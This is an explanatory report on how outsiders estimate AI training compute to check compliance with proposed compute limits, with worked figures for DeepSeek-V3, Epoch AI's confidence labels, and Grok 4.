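It is also hard to tell how many chips a company can use. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the compute used by five leading developers, which it distinguishes from the compute they own because some rent most of their chips. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty in China, where Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

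Spending can help in estimating training compute when the number of chips is unknown. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Public companies have to disclose more than private ones. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai reported their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compared this spending with the compute used in the final training runs of models released about three months later. The accounts can be used to estimate the most compute each company could have paid for, but they do not show how it divided the compute between experiments and final runs.

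### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its DeepSeek-V3 model in December 2024, along with unusually detailed figures about its training. The model has about 670 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also said that it used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. Running at full 16-bit speed for two months, they could perform:

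2,048 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The declared training would therefore have required 31 per cent of peak speed, which is normal for a language model. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak speed is twice as high, so the true maximum could be close to 2 × 10^25. The declared figures are consistent with each other, but they all come from DeepSeek.

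In January 2025, several American commentators doubted that DeepSeek had so few chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that it had about 50,000 H100s, which US export controls would have barred it from buying. Others questioned the reported cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had said from the start that this covered only the final training, not earlier research and experiments.

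Much of the argument was about DeepSeek's total resources, not the size of the V3 training run. The company could have owned 50,000 advanced chips and used 2,048 of them to train V3. But if Wang was right that it had 50,000, the number of chips doesn't rule out a run larger than about 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in two months.

The published weights confirm the number of parameters, so the remaining uncertainty is mainly about the number of training tokens. To reach 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 45 trillion tokens, three times the declared number. That would have been a lot for a model released in 2024, but not impossible, since Alibaba later used about 36 trillion for Qwen3. The dispute doesn't seem to have produced an independent count of DeepSeek's chips or training tokens.

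The evidence that V3 exceeded 10^24 FLOP is much stronger. To stay below that, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on fewer than 4.5 trillion tokens and then overstate the number, even though a larger total made its efficiency claims less impressive. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that V3 would break Scher and colleagues' limit, but has to rely partly on DeepSeek's word that it would comply with a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

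### How uncertain Epoch AI's estimates are

Most of the outside estimates in public debate come from Epoch AI. It uses the developer's figure when there is one. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations from the model's design and data, or failing that, to work from the hardware. It uses benchmarks when other details are scarce. Each database entry gets one of three confidence labels, each with a 90 per cent interval. An estimate shows which side of a limit a model is on only if it differs from the limit by more than its margin of error.

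| Label | Margin of error in either direction | Estimates too close to a 10^25 limit to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. Taken literally, the "speculative" label means the usual figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be anything from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since the reported number of chips gives a much narrower range. The labels are broad categories, and each reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data is least certain.

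Estimates for closed models can also depend on one another. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP. It supposes that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a larger version of that model, and that Claude Opus 4 is larger still. From this it estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, a figure it labels speculative. If the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wrong, the other two may be wrong in the same direction.

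Much less is known about the leading closed models of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers may have trained larger models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but it can count only those whose compute it can estimate. Developers could make these estimates easier by disclosing more about their hardware. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores developers on what they disclose about pre-training, and gives credit for hardware only if they report both the type and the number of chips.

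### Which questions outsiders can answer

Outside evidence is strongest when a developer has few chips and the suspected run is very large. A company running 2,048 H100s for a full year at 60 per cent of their 8-bit peak speed could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chip count is right, the company could not have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in that year, but it could have trained one with 10^25, so the same evidence would not show that it had complied with a lower limit.

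Outsiders can also identify some models that are far above a limit. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were 31 times too high, training it would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds a limit of 10^25. But the estimate is half of 10^27, which is too close for anyone outside xAI to say with confidence whether the model complied with the limits that Miotti and Aguirre propose.

For models closer to a limit, an outside estimate can help a verifier decide which declarations to examine. An estimate accurate to within a factor of three would raise suspicion about the imaginary developer that divided all its figures by five, but one accurate only to within a factor of ten would not. The verifier would then need the developer's records, or a bill from its cloud provider, to show what had happened.

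Estimating compute from a model's scores or answers requires access to the model, so these methods cannot detect a model that its owner keeps secret. For a secret model, outsiders can only calculate an upper bound from the number of chips the owner has, and that bound is only as accurate as the chip count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner, so a company or government could have more chips than outsiders have counted.
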